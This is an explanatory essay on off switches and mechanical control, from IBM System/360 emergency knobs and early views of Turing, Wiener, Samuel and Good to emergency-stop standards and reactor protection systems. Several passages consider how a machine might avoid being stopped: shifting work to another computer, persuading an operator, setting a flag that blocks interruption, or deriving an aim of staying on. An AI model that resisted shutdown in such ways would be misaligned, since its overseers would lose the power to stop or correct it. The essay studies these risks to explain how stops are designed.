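# Off switches, human final control and the mechanical control of intelligent machines

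## What an off switch is, and what makes control mechanical

An off switch is any device or procedure that lets a person stop a machine. Off switches matter to the study of artificial intelligence because early writers on thinking machines relied on the idea that people will stay safe, however capable computers become, as long as they can cut the power and keep final control. Whether that is true depends partly on the kind of switch.

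IBM announced the System/360 family of mainframe computers in April 1964, and their consoles had a knob labelled "Emergency Pull". In its operating guide for the Model 30, one of the smaller machines, IBM (1966) explained that the knob removed all primary electrical power, including power to every on-line input and output unit, "with no regard to sequencing". The console also had an ordinary Power Off key, which shut the system down in an orderly way. If the processor had just read a memory location and not yet written the contents back, the key forced that write first to preserve them. The Emergency Pull skipped this step, and IBM warned that it might alter what was in storage. On the larger Model 65, according to a passage from IBM's manual reproduced in Retroist's *What does the Big Red Button on IBM mainframes do?*, the knob turned off everything past the power-entry terminal on every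 unit in the system and every unit that an operator could switch onto it, including off-line ones.

*Iconic consoles of the IBM System/360 mainframes, 55 years old* (Shirriff, 2019) describes the emergency power knob on these consoles. When somebody pulled the knob, a tab popped out and kept it from being pushed back in until a customer engineer (one of IBM's own repair staff) opened the console and pressed the tab back in. The effect, and presumably the purpose, was that a trained person could check the machine, which had lost power in mid-operation, and whatever had made an operator pull the knob, before the power came back on.

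Programmers told exaggerated stories about what happened behind the panel. In one, a guillotine blade cut the power cable. The slang-dictionary entry *Big Red Switch* records another, about the Model 91, in which the switch fired a non-conducting bolt into the main power feed. In Shirriff's account, the knob only de-energised a relay.

IBM's *2075 Processing Unit* (1966), the engineering manual for the Model 75, describes the emergency switch circuit. A small power supply sends 24 volts through all the emergency switches to a relay. While current flows, the relay holds its contacts closed, which energises a contactor, a heavy-duty relay that carries the 208-volt mains into the machine. If any switch opens, the relay's contacts open and the contactor then disconnects the mains, with no step carried out by a program. A broken wire in the 24-volt circuit would have the same effect.

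IBM had ordinary dangers in mind. Ken Shields, recalling the switch long afterwards on a mailing list for users of IBM computers, listed fire, vandalism, and clothing caught in the equipment, "particularly ties in chain printers". This is one man's memory rather than a design document, but IBM's manuals fit it. In its handbook for field engineers, IBM told them not to work alone around dangerous voltages, and to lock or tag the wall switch after turning it off. In its installation manual, it asked customers to put power disconnects within easy reach of the operator and next to each exit door, in addition to the emergency switches on the machines. The only hostile party on Shields's list is a human vandal, and none of these precautions was designed for a computer that might resist being turned off.

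### A command and a breaker

The same control panel had a key marked "Interrupt". On the Model 30, pressing it recorded in memory that a request from outside was waiting, but according to the guide, the system "recognizes this interruption only if programmed to do so". On the Model 75, the request had to wait its turn with any other requests for the processor. A programmer could write a program that halted whenever an operator pressed Interrupt, and the key would then usually work as an off switch. If the program contained no such provision, or if a fault had damaged the part that did the halting, pressing the key would not stop the machine.

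Interrupt and the Emergency Pull are both physical objects operated by hand, so being physical cannot be what makes a control mechanical. Interrupt is a "stop" command that the computer's own program must read and obey, while the Emergency Pull is a breaker that cuts the current whatever the program does.

*Mechanical control* is control by a simple physical device, such as a switch, a breaker or a valve, that works whatever the machine's program does. A stop button that only sends a request to the software therefore does not qualify. The word "mechanical" is used a little loosely here, since relays and contactors also count and are electrical.

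The *control channel* is the path a stop command takes from the person to the power supply or the moving parts. For the Emergency Pull on the Model 75, the channel consists of a switch, a relay and a contactor. For Interrupt, it runs through the processor and the program, which the operator may want to stop. *Physical isolation* means that the control channel shares no wiring, processor, software or network with the computer it governs. The Model 75 does not quite meet this standard, because the 24-volt supply that holds the relay closed also feeds the machine's power-control circuits. This does not compromise the stop, since a failure of that supply also cuts the mains power.

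*Logical separation* is a weaker form, enforced by software rules on shared hardware, and it works only as long as the software does. Suppose only the operating system can cancel users' programs, and no user's program can access the code that does the cancelling. That code and the users' programs are then logically separate, but they share a processor and memory, so an error in the operating system can remove the barrier without any change to the hardware. Faults are common enough that engineers would have reason to prefer isolation even if no machine ever misbehaved on purpose.

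*Human final control* is an arrangement in which a person's decision to stop or overrule the machine prevails over anything the machine decides. It is different from mechanical control, though people often confuse the two. The System/360's Emergency Pull provided both, but either can exist without the other. The Model 30 had thermal switches that cut system power when the room became too hot, which is mechanical control with no person involved. On the Model 75, an operator who wanted to carry on despite the heat could press the thermal reset key, but according to IBM's manual, the key had no effect until the overheating had passed. A user whose software always stops when they type "cancel" has human final control for as long as the software keeps doing so, but has no mechanical control.

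### Stopping, pausing, overruling and correcting

People who speak of controlling a machine may mean any of four things, and the Model 30 had a different control for each.

An operator pulled the knob to stop the machine outright. The key marked "Stop" only paused it, and the Start key then resumed the program with the machine's state intact. To overrule the program, the operator paused it, dialled in an address and pressed "Set IC", which replaced the address of the next instruction with the one dialled in. To correct the program, the operator paused it and used the "Store" key to write a new value into memory, changing the data or the program itself. The hardware's memory protection did not apply to changes made from the console, so the operator could write to areas that programs could not.

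The Stop key is hard to classify as either a command or a breaker. It worked without the program's cooperation, but it relied on the processor's own circuits working properly and gave no physical isolation. The processor stopped only after it had finished the current instruction, serviced all pending interruptions and completed every input or output operation in progress, including any chain of such operations already under way. Pressing the key therefore would not immediately stop a printer that was already printing. IBM's guide explains that data could still arrive from terminals even after the processor had stopped.

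With these four controls, correcting the machine was more useful than just stopping it, because a corrected machine could go back to work, but it also required far more of the machine to be in order. The Store key worked only while the processor's clock was stopped, and if the operator pressed it only briefly while a data channel was using the memory, the new value was never written. The guide advised operators to display the location afterwards and check. The Emergency Pull needed almost nothing from the computer, but it could only stop the machine, not correct it. No control on the Model 30 was both as reliable as the Emergency Pull and as useful as the keys, though arguments for the off switch tend to assume both qualities.

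### Five conditions for a successful stop

A switch that works is not yet a stop that works. For a person to prevent harm by switching off a machine, five things must all be true:

1. Someone learns in time that the machine needs stopping.
2. Someone with the authority to stop it decides to do so.
3. The command travels by a path that the machine cannot alter.
4. The machine does not prevent the stop in some other way.
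5. Stopping the machine ends the harm.

The tie caught in the chain printer meets all of these conditions. The victim knows at once, and nobody needs to ask a manager. The knob is on the console, the printer has no other source of power, and the danger is over when the chain stops moving. The Emergency Pull suited this case, which is about as easy as such cases get. Now suppose the circumstances change while the knob, its relay and its contactor still work perfectly.

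Suppose a payroll program that runs at night contains an error. The console lights flicker much as they do on any other night, so someone across the room can't tell that a sum is wrong. IBM's installation manual recommended that customers monitor the computer room outside operating hours and install a fire detection system with an alarm, but a fire detector doesn't respond to bad arithmetic. Nobody has a reason to use the knob, even though it is available all night.

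An operator might also suspect the error but hesitate to pull the knob. A Model 30 rented for about $8,000 a month, by Shirriff's figures, and pulling the knob might damage the contents of storage and would mean calling an engineer. *Big Red Switch* adds that people "get fired for pulling them", especially inappropriately. A slang dictionary is weak evidence of what employers did, but the incentive is plausible. Designers also face a trade-off, because a switch that is easy to reach in an emergency is easy to hit by mistake, and a guard against mistakes can slow down someone who means to use it. Keith, another contributor to a mailing list about IBM machines, remembered hearing from his customer engineer that people brushing past some later systems had accidentally knocked off a rocker-type emergency switch, and that IBM's remedy was a plastic shroud and some super glue.

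The machine may also keep running even though the switch has worked. A battery can cause this without anyone intending it. IBM's *Unit emergency power off* describes an arrangement for one of the company's later servers that links the computer room's emergency switch to the server's own, so that one action disconnects both the power cords and the internal backup battery. A breaker on the mains alone would leave the battery connected. A more capable machine might avoid being stopped in other ways, such as moving its work to a second computer or persuading the operator not to switch it off. The Model 30 could do neither, so its designers did not need to consider these possibilities.

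Finally, the harm may continue after the machine stops. If a faulty payroll program has already printed its cheques and the office has posted them, cutting the power won't bring them back. If a fire has spread from the computer's cabinet to the ceiling, it can keep burning without the computer's electricity. Stopping the machine can also cause harm. Shirriff mentions that System/360 machines managed the nation's air traffic control, and pulling the knob on one of those could have endangered aircraft.

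The control channel did not fail in any of these variations. Physical isolation means the switch is wired so that nothing the computer computes or transmits can change the path from the switch to the contactor. This secures the third condition. Without it, a faulty program could defeat a stop that everyone wanted and had ordered in time. But the wiring does not alert anyone to an error, give a nervous operator the authority to act, or bring back a posted cheque. It also does not rule out every kind of interference with the switch. A robot whose arm could reach the knob and hold it in could defeat an isolated channel from the outside, which falls under the fourth condition.

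A little arithmetic shows how much this limits the value of a better switch. Let *p*₁ be the probability that someone learns of the danger in time, *p*₂ the probability that someone then decides to stop the machine, and so on down the list, each probability taken on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. The probability that the stop succeeds is the product

*P* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

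Suppose, for illustration, that each factor is 0.9, so *P* is about 0.59. Perfect isolation would raise *p*₃ to 1 and *P* to about 0.66. About a third of cases would still end badly with a perfect breaker, and spending more on the breaker would not prevent any of them.

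## Why early writers on intelligent machines relied on the off switch

A breaker secures one of the five conditions for a successful stop, but in the first decades of electronic computing people sometimes spoke as though it secured all five. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes* (Ascher, 1962), a survey of science fiction about computers, quotes a local newspaper editorial that reassured readers with "uneasy feelings" about machines taking over the world that "one can always pull out the plug". Ascher suspected that the fear troubled the public more than it troubled novelists. She also quoted a critic who had noticed that some of the fiction showed "a complacency" about people's ability to keep their creations under physical control.

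### The argument and what it takes for granted

Spelled out, the reasoning behind the editorial writer's remark goes something like this:

1. A computer runs only while it receives electrical power.
2. People supply that power and can cut it at any time.
3. A computer without power does nothing.
4. Therefore, people can stop a computer at any time.
5. Therefore, people keep the last word, however intelligent the computer becomes.

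Premises 1 and 3 are hard to dispute for any computer of the period. A large part of the argument's appeal is that it seems to work as well for a machine cleverer than its owners as for one that prints payroll cheques, since none of the premises mentions how intelligent the computer is.

The argument is weak because "can" has two senses. If Anna doesn't know the combination to a safe, she can open it in the sense that her fingers are able to turn the dial to the right numbers, but in a more useful sense she can't, because she doesn't know which numbers those are. Premise 2 is true of almost any computer in the first sense, since a person can physically pull the plug. But the conclusion is reassuring only if it is true in the second sense, which requires that the person also knows when to pull the plug and is in a position to do it.

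The step from 4 to 5 also supports a weaker conclusion than it seems to, because pulling the plug stops a machine without correcting it. The step is fair if "the last word" means human final control over whether the machine runs, but it fails if the phrase means control over what the machine does while running.

Premise 2 also rests on four assumptions that nobody needed to state in 1950: there is one machine, people know where it is, an operator is present, and the machine has no interest of its own in continuing to run. All four were true of the first computers. In June 1951 Maurice Wilkes, who had designed the EDSAC computer at Cambridge University, told BBC listeners that one could count the working electronic computers on the fingers of one hand. Such machines were also difficult to keep on. Jones (2004) reports in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines* that the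 EDSAC, which had 3,000 valves, typically ran for only minutes between failures in its early days.

The assumption that there would be only one machine was the first to fail. According to Hong (2004), in *Man and Machine in the 1960s*, American manufacturers were using seven general-purpose digital computers in 1951 and 7,500 ten years later. The increase alone does little to weaken the argument for the off switch, because each machine can still be turned off separately. The argument is weaker if the machines share their work, as I. J. Good, a British statistician who wrote early and often about machines more intelligent than people, expected them to. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, thought it would be economical for intelligent machines to communicate and act as one, so that it would be "a matter of definition" whether there was one machine or several.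 He also imagined low-grade robots whose "brains" would probably be in the main machines, in constant communication with their bodies. Cutting the power to such a robot would stop its body but leave its program running elsewhere.

Good took this further, half in jest, writing that if America and Russia each built one of these machines, the two would presumably decide to connect themselves together, perhaps by satellite. He welcomed this as a possible route to world government. But it weakens the off-switch argument, since an American official could then cut the power to only half of the machine. Good did not raise this difficulty. He wanted there to be, sooner or later, a single machine under the control of the United Nations, but his stated reason was that several machines might come into conflict. His plan would have restored the single machine in a known place, but it would also have given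 the switch to an international organisation that might be slow to agree on using it.

Assuming that an operator is on hand conflicts with the purpose of an automatic computer. Douglas Hartree, a Cambridge mathematical physicist who opened the BBC series, defined an automatic machine as one that can do calculations of any length "without the attention of an operator" once it has its instructions. An owner who must keep someone beside the switch loses some of the benefit of automation. The critic Lewis Mumford made a related point about whole systems of production in 1964. As Hong recounts, Mumford held that centralised technology had always had one serious weakness, its dependence on people who resist and sometimes disobey, and that automation had now overcome it. Workers who can walk out are a kind of off switch, though a clumsy one, and Mumford worried that automation removes it.

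Good also briefly questioned the assumption that a machine has no interest in continuing to run. He wrote that what he called a selfish machine might not wish to design a much better one to replace itself. His remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. This might remove the machine's reason for refusing the design work, but an owner who wanted to switch it off would then face a larger machine that was still selfish.

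### Turing's strategic moments

Alan Turing mentioned the switch more than a decade before the editorial writer did. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk on BBC radio's Third Programme on 15 May 1951, Turing (1951) spoke of keeping machines in a subservient position "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He was making a rather different point from the off-switch argument, though the phrase looks like an early endorsement of it when read out of context.

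He was the third of five speakers in the series, and the first two had disagreed about a remark by Ada Lovelace, the nineteenth-century mathematician who wrote about Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Lovelace had said that the machine could do whatever people know how to order it to do. Hartree took this to mean that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". Max Newman, a Manchester mathematician, had reservations. He told listeners that it is not difficult to write a program of moderate length whose operations become so complex that even its author cannot predict them.

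Turing went further than Newman. He agreed that a machine does only what people order it to do, and that anything else would be a mechanical fault, but he held that the people giving the orders need not know what the consequences will be. He compared the programmer to a gardener whose seed comes up whether or not he understands germination.

The sentence about turning off the power comes near the end, where Turing moved from the rational arguments against thinking machines to what he called the irrational ones. He said that many people simply dislike the idea, and he could see why. A thinking machine might think more intelligently than people do, and even if people could keep the machines subservient, for instance by turning off the power, they would feel "greatly humbled" as a species. By saying "even if", Turing only supposed, for the sake of argument, that this method might work.

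He then compared the danger to the possibility of pigs or rats overtaking humanity. People have stopped worrying about that because they have lived alongside these animals for so long without seeing their intelligence increase much. He thought the danger from machines was much closer and, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. He noted that speakers on the subject customarily offer "a grain of comfort" by claiming that no machine could ever imitate some particular human characteristic, and he declined to do so.

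The broadcast is therefore poor evidence that Turing relied on the off switch, but better evidence that the idea was already familiar, since he could mention it in passing to a general audience and expect them to follow. Two years earlier, Berkeley's popular book on computers, *Giant brains; or, Machines that think* (1949), had ended with a chapter on the broader question of how society might control such machines.

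Turning off the power at "strategic moments," as Turing put it, also differs from using an emergency stop. The operator of a System/360 pulled the emergency knob once, when something had visibly gone wrong. Turing's operator would turn off the power repeatedly, perhaps before anything had gone wrong, and would need some idea of what the machine was about to do in order to choose the moments well. Yet Turing had just told his listeners that people may give a machine orders without knowing where those orders will lead, and he did not explain how the person at the switch would know more than the programmer.

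### Two reassurances that people ran together

Hartree and the editorial writer offered different reassurances. Hartree argued that a computer does only what its programmer has worked out for it, so there is no independent agent to fear. The editorial writer said that people could cut the power if a computer did become such an agent. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other. A missile with no radio receiver, for example, does exactly what its designers built it to do, but nobody can call it back after launch. A chain can restrain a guard dog even though the dog has a will of its own.

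The American mathematician Norbert Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In May 1960, he published *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) in the journal *Science*, adapted from a lecture he had given in Chicago the previous December. The article described a common belief that a machine can produce only what people have put into it. People often took this to mean that a machine must remain subject to its makers, who could interfere with its operation or change its policy whenever they liked. Wiener wanted his readers to reject this attitude entirely.

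His main exhibit was a program that learned to play checkers, of the kind that IBM had developed. A simple version of such a program scores each possible move by adding up several features of the position that would follow, such as the number of pieces won or lost and how freely the remaining pieces can move:

*V* = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Here each *f* is a feature, each *w* is a weight for how much that feature counts, and the program plays the move with the highest *V*. If the weights stay fixed, an opponent can learn how the program plays and exploit it. A learning program stops from time to time to review its past games, looks for the weights that would have best matched the games it won, and uses them when it resumes play. The programmer writes the features and the rule for adjusting the weights, and the program calculates the weights by following that rule.

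Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, a checkers program could clearly outplay the person who had written it. He concluded that such programs "most definitely escape" from their makers' completely effective control. On an ordinary understanding of control, this is an overstatement. A programmer who loses to his own program can no longer foresee and dictate how it plays, but he can still halt the computer in the middle of a game, so he retains final control.

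Unpredictable play alone does not make the off switch a problem, so Wiener added two points. The first is that a machine may act so fast that people learn too late when to turn it off. The second concerns obedience and would apply even to a slow machine.

### Subservience and intelligence

Wiener compared the owner of an intelligent machine to the owner of a slave. He wrote that slavery is cruel but also self-contradictory, because the owner wants a slave who is both intelligent enough to be useful and subservient. In his words, "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together." He imagined a clever Greek philosopher enslaved by a duller Roman, and thought the philosopher must often have dominated his master's actions rather than obeyed his wishes.

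It is tempting to read this as a prediction of revolt. An intelligent slave resents his position, wants his freedom, and eventually acts on the wish. On that reading the argument has an obvious gap, because a machine may have no resentment and no wish for freedom. The Greek in Wiener's example does not revolt, however. He remains a slave, and the Roman follows his advice. This suggests a different argument, which needs no resentment:

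1. An intelligent assistant is valuable because it makes judgements that its owner could not make unaided.
2. If the owner acts only on judgements that he can check for himself, he gives up much of this value.
3. If he acts on the rest without checking them, the assistant decides what he does.
4. So the more an owner gains from an assistant's intelligence, the more the assistant directs him.

On this reading of Wiener's example, the Roman slaveholder can sell, beat or chain up his slave, but this power does not help him because he never sees a reason to use it. He has come to rely on the slave for his view of what there is reason to do. In the same way, the owner of a very capable machine might have a working off switch and never use it, because every report about how things are going comes from the machine. Premises 1 to 4 of the off-switch argument would all be true, but that would not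 help the owner.

Wiener's argument has little historical support, since he named no actual slave and his "must have" marks a guess. The word "complete" also makes his claim easier to defend but less interesting. Perhaps nobody can have complete subservience together with complete intelligence, but an owner might be content with a good deal of both. A checkers program has considerable skill in one narrow field, and nobody takes its advice about anything else.

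Step 4 is also less alarming than it sounds. Most patients follow their doctor's advice without being able to check the reasoning, and few would say the doctor dominates them. This is tolerable because the doctor mostly wants what the patient wants, and because other doctors can give a second opinion. So an assistant that directs its owner is dangerous mainly when its aims differ from the owner's and nobody else can notice. Wiener's argument shows that people still need to ask what a machine is aiming at even if they can switch it off, but it doesn't show that the machine's aims will be bad.

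### Samuel's reply, and what it leaves open

Arthur Samuel of IBM replied to Wiener in *Science* that September. Samuel had written the best-known checkers program that learned from its games, which Wiener had used as an example. Wiener had also retold the story of a fisherman who frees a genie and finds that it has vowed to kill him. "A machine is not a genie," Samuel answered (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He wrote that a machine does not work by magic, has no will, and puts out only what someone has put in, apart from an occasional malfunction. He argued that any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's own, "as specified in advance", or "subsidiary intentions" derived from these by rules the programmer also specified. Samuel thought that anyone who disagreed must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion.

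The press repeated the reassurance. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reprints a 1960 newspaper page with a headline reporting that IBM's experts saw no threat of electronic brains taking over. IBM had an obvious interest in saying so because it sold computers, but that doesn't make Samuel wrong.

Samuel was right about a good deal. A checkers program does not want to win as a person does, and it will not decide to take up chess. In Ambrose Bierce's story "Moxon's Master", which Ascher includes in her survey, a chess-playing automaton loses its temper at being checkmated and strangles its inventor. The formula above could not lead to this, because the program can only output legal moves. At worst, an unexpected set of weights would make it choose surprising ones. Samuel's reply therefore answers the fear that malice will appear in a machine out of nowhere.

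He seems not to have noticed how much he conceded with the phrase "subsidiary intentions". A subsidiary intention is one that the machine derives from the aims and rules it has been given, and the person who supplies them may have no idea what the machine will derive. Good described a program that proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. Call the triangle AOB, with OA and OB the equal sides. The program compared the triangle with itself read in the opposite order, BOA. Since OA equals OB and the angle at O is the same either way, the two are congruent, so the base angles are equal. The proof surprised people, even though every step follows from what the programmers put in. Good thought that some of the proofs such programs found were better than anything their programmers would have come up with.

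"Nothing comes out which has not been put in" can mean that the programmer's instructions and the data together determine everything the machine does. That is true of Samuel's program and the geometry program, and Turing had said as much on the radio nine years earlier. The phrase can also mean that the programmer knew what would come out. Only this meaning would reassure anybody, and it is false of both programs. By 1962, Good thought the slogan that computers do only what people program them to do was becoming less convincing.

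An unforeseen aim can be harmful in a way that an unforeseen proof or checkers strategy is not, as another of Wiener's examples shows. He thought it likely that armed forces would use learning machines to program the pushing of the button in a nuclear war. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, so its programmers would have to use war games, with rules for scoring a victory. Wiener warned that if the rules did not match what the country wanted, the machine might well find a policy that won on points at the cost of national survival.

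Samuel's account fits this case. The programmers intend to protect the country, but the goal they specify in advance is a high score. Using rules that they also wrote, the machine derives from that goal a policy under which the country is destroyed. The machine has no will, and its policy follows without magic from what the programmers put in. The intention they specified differs from the one they had, and nobody notices until the machine acts. Samuel's choice between magic and an illusory human will is therefore a false one, because Wiener's danger requires neither.

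A defender of Samuel could answer that programmers should be more careful and should limit what a machine can do, as the rules of checkers limit the checkers program. This is good advice, and it may be enough for narrow machines. But it differs from Samuel's own claim, because it makes safety depend on the programmers' care and on limits to the machine's outputs, either of which can fail. It also does not rule out a machine forming a subsidiary aim of staying on. A machine that is off completes no tasks, so a machine might derive this aim from many different goals. The absence of a will does not settle whether any machine would do so.

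Samuel had not changed his mind two decades later. In a draft review of an older essay by Wiener, Samuel (1981) wrote that Wiener's later writing showed "an almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation. He much preferred the older essay, in which Wiener had written that the machine is dangerous as "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", not as an independent will. Samuel wrote that this conclusion was still valid, even though computers had grown far more complex since then.

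The sentence that Samuel approved of describes the war-game machine fairly well, since its programmers write down the wrong victory conditions and the machine has missiles with which to pursue them. Samuel and Wiener may never have disagreed on the question of will. In another version of the draft, Samuel complained that Wiener's followers were "flaying the computer for man's failings". His concern was who deserves the blame. Someone can hold the programmers entirely responsible and still share Wiener's concern in 1960, which was whether anyone could stop the machine before the damage was done.

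### Good's docile machine

Good (1959) wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* that once people have a good enough machine, they can set it to design a better one, and an "explosion" will follow in which machines take over all the problems of science and technology. He thought that whether this ends in utopia or in the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem, and that the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings.

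In a later paper, Good (1966) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of even the cleverest person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones. It would therefore be the last invention that people ever need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Gizmodo notes that people who quote this often leave out the proviso. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening claim, that human survival depends on building such a machine early. If Good was right, leaving the machine switched off would also endanger human survival, and the off switch is not the harmless precaution that the editorial writer took it to be.

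Good's proviso almost reverses the off-switch argument. The editorial writer's readers already knew how to keep control, whatever the machine was like, but Good's owners have to learn how from the machine. This looks circular, because if the machine is docile, its instructions are honest but its owners have less need of them. If it isn't, they badly need a method but have no reason to trust the one it gives them.

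The reasoning isn't entirely circular, because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Almost anyone can follow the proof about the isosceles triangle, including people who would never have thought of it. An ultraintelligent machine might propose a method of control that human engineers could verify without trusting the machine. A machine that is docile today might also help its owners control a successor that is not. Both possibilities depend on the method being simple enough for people to check, which Good's definition does not guarantee.

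### Control without understanding or trust

In these passages, Samuel, Good and Wiener each placed safety in the machine's instructions or aims. Samuel relied on the programmer's specifications and the rules for deriving further ones, and Good relied on the machine's docility and its aim of serving people. Wiener wanted people to be quite sure, before starting a machine they could not interrupt, that they had given it the purpose they really wanted. Novelists used a similar device, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being. According to a critic cited by Ascher, writers' widespread use of the laws strengthened the idea of the robot as a servant that does not rebel.

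All of these safeguards depend on someone getting the machine's internal workings right, and in 1960 nobody knew how to do that for a machine that could think. Turing had admitted in his broadcast that very little was known about how to program one. A researcher who can't yet write a program that thinks can't write one that thinks and reliably has the goal of serving people, or inspect a finished one to confirm that it has that goal.

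The off switch could seem essential even to people who expected never to use it, because it worked whether or not anyone understood the machine. An electrician could install it and test it on an ordinary machine, and it would cut the current in the same way if the program later became far more intelligent. The person pulling it did not need to follow the machine's reasoning or know whether the trouble came from a burnt-out valve, a careless specification, an unforeseen subsidiary aim, or a will of the kind that Samuel thought impossible. The switch would also work whether or not computers could think, a question on which Hartree and Turing disagreed.

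The off switch also allowed for mistakes about the machine's goals. An owner with a working switch does not have to get the goal right before starting the machine, because she can turn it off if she notices the mistake in time and the machine has not interfered with the switch.

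## Why the means of stopping a machine is kept separate from its computer

Engineers protect an off switch from the machine it controls mostly by keeping the two separate. They do this even in factories, power stations and chemical plants, where nobody thinks the computer wants anything.

### Four reasons for a separate stop

The most obvious reason is that a fault in the computer should not disable the stop. A factory press might have a stop button that sends a signal to the same computer that moves the press. The program checks the button a hundred times a second and halts the press if someone has pushed it. If an error sends the program into an endless loop while the press is moving, the press keeps running and the program never checks the button again, so pushing it does nothing.

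A stop button that works through the machine's computer can fail when it is needed, even if it is very reliable on average. If the computer works properly 99.9% of the time, so does the button. But operators press the button when something has gone wrong, and sometimes the fault is in the computer. In those cases the button may almost never work. The useful figure is the chance that the button works when somebody needs it, and a separate circuit can improve that figure even if it is no more reliable on average than the computer.

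A computer with no fault can also defeat a stop if its program can change how the stop works. Suppose the press has a maintenance mode in which it ignores the button, and the program stores a 1 in memory when that mode is on. A mistake elsewhere in the program might write that 1, an intruder might write it deliberately, or a learning program might come to write it because its score went up whenever nobody could interrupt it. People disagree about how likely the last case is, but the designer of the switch doesn't have to settle that. If the button opens a contact in the motor's power supply, and no wire runs from the computer to that contact, nothing the program writes in memory can keep the button from cutting the power.

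This reason matters most for intelligent machines. A defence against a list of known tricks gets weaker as a program gets better at finding new ones. Leaving out the wire between the computer and the off switch rules out any trick that would have used that wire, however capable the program becomes, but it doesn't rule out other tricks.

A separate stopping device can also be simple enough for people to test exhaustively. An emergency circuit with ten switches, each either open or closed, has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states, and a technician could try them all. A program that takes a single 64-bit number has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Most programs also store earlier results that affect their later responses, which further increases the number of cases to test.

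IEC 61508, the parent standard for electronic safety systems, classes a system as "low complexity" if its designers know how each component can fail and can work out completely how the whole system will behave when one does. A typical example is a limit switch that cuts off a motor through a contactor. BSI, the British standards body, has posted a draft of one part of the next edition. The draft does not apply to low-complexity systems, but it has notes on artificial intelligence, which is far more complex than a limit switch.

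Besides testing a program, it is sometimes possible to prove mathematically that it meets its specification for every input. This is worth doing for a small program that controls a stop, but the proof will not catch mistakes in the specification, and it usually assumes that the processor works. The technician's 1,024 tests are also limited, because contacts wear out and the tests show only that they worked that day.

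The remaining reason is that a simple circuit can easily be made *fail-safe*, meaning that a loss of power or signal puts the machine in its safe state. The emergency circuit of the System/360 Model 75 carried a constant current, so a broken wire would have stopped the machine immediately. If the circuit had carried no current until someone pressed the button, a broken wire could have gone unnoticed until an emergency.

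Some faults get past this arrangement. If the two wires to the button touch, current flows around the button and the relay stays closed even when someone pushes it. Contacts can also weld together. So designers often run two circuits to one button and compare them, and they use buttons in which the push forces the contacts apart. More fundamentally, a fail-safe design needs a safe state to fail into. A press has one because it does nothing without power, but an aeroplane in flight has none.

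### Emergency stops on machines

The international rules for factory machines draw on all four reasons, but they also allow a good deal of electronics. *Safety of machinery* (ISO 13850, 2015) sets out what an emergency stop has to do. The 2015 edition is still current, though the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began a periodic review of it in October 2025.

Under ISO 13850, a single human action must be enough to start the emergency stop. The stop must be available at all times and must override every other function in every operating mode. It lasts until a person resets it by hand. No start command may take effect before then, and the reset itself must not start the machine. A faulty program that keeps issuing start commands therefore cannot undo the stop. The buttons also latch mechanically, so a catch holds the circuit open and the program has no means of releasing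 it.

ISO also asks designers to make the stop safe enough that deciding to use it "does not require the consideration of the resultant effects". This matters because a successful stop also depends on someone deciding to stop the machine in time. The operator of a System/360 had to weigh the consequences of pulling the knob, whereas ISO's rule has the designer weigh them beforehand so that a frightened person does not have to.

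ISO claims less for the emergency stop than did the editorial writer who trusted in pulling out the plug. The stop only complements other protections, and manufacturers may not substitute it for guards around moving parts. The standard exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

Overriding everything else does not always mean cutting all the power. A magnetic chuck is an electromagnet that holds a piece of metal in place while a machine works on it, and if it loses power while the piece is spinning, the piece may fly across the room. ISO notes that such equipment may have to keep running during a stop. IEC 60204-1, a related standard on the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three categories of stop:

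- **Category 0** cuts power to the moving parts at once, and they coast to rest or a mechanical brake stops them.
- **Category 1** uses the machine's power to bring it to a controlled halt, and then cuts the power.
- **Category 2** brings the machine to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1. Category 2 is not allowed because it leaves the motors live, so a faulty command can start the machine moving again. A heavy saw blade might spin for a minute after a category 0 stop, while in a category 1 stop its motor could brake it in a few seconds. Category 1 would then be safer, but only if the braking electronics work for those few seconds. A designer can limit this dependence with a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the blade has stopped.

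The International Electrotechnical Commission's current version of the standard (IEC, 2021) covers programmable electronic equipment as well as ordinary wiring. IEC's *Safety of machinery* summarises its rules on stopping, which include "safe torque off", in which a motor's drive withholds the current that turns the motor while the mains supply stays connected. A program may also read the emergency button and control when the power is cut, as long as the control system meets the standards for safety-related electronics, such as IEC 62061. The March 2026 edition of IEC 62061 (IEC, 2026) sets requirements for the software and for how independent its verification must be.

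The emergency button on a modern machine may well lead to a small computer. This often isn't mechanical control in the sense used here, because a program stands between the button and the motor. But the small computer is usually separate from the one that runs the machine. It has one short program, which the machine's ordinary software cannot rewrite in a properly designed machine. Such designs keep most of the separation but lose some of the simplicity.

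### Reactors and chemical plants

A nuclear power station has a control system that keeps the reactor at the desired power and a protection system that shuts it down if something goes badly wrong. The General Design Criteria, published in the eCFR, the US government's online edition of federal regulations, set the basic US rules for both. Criterion 24 requires the two systems to be separate enough that if any one part of the control system fails, or any one part they share, what remains still meets all the protection system's requirements for reliability, redundancy and independence.

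This allows some sharing. Suppose a reactor has four pressure sensors, and the protection system shuts the reactor down when any two of them read too high. The control system uses one of the same sensors. If that sensor sticks at a low reading, the control system raises the pressure and the protection system can't use that sensor to detect the rise, so a single fault both causes the danger and disables part of the defence against it.

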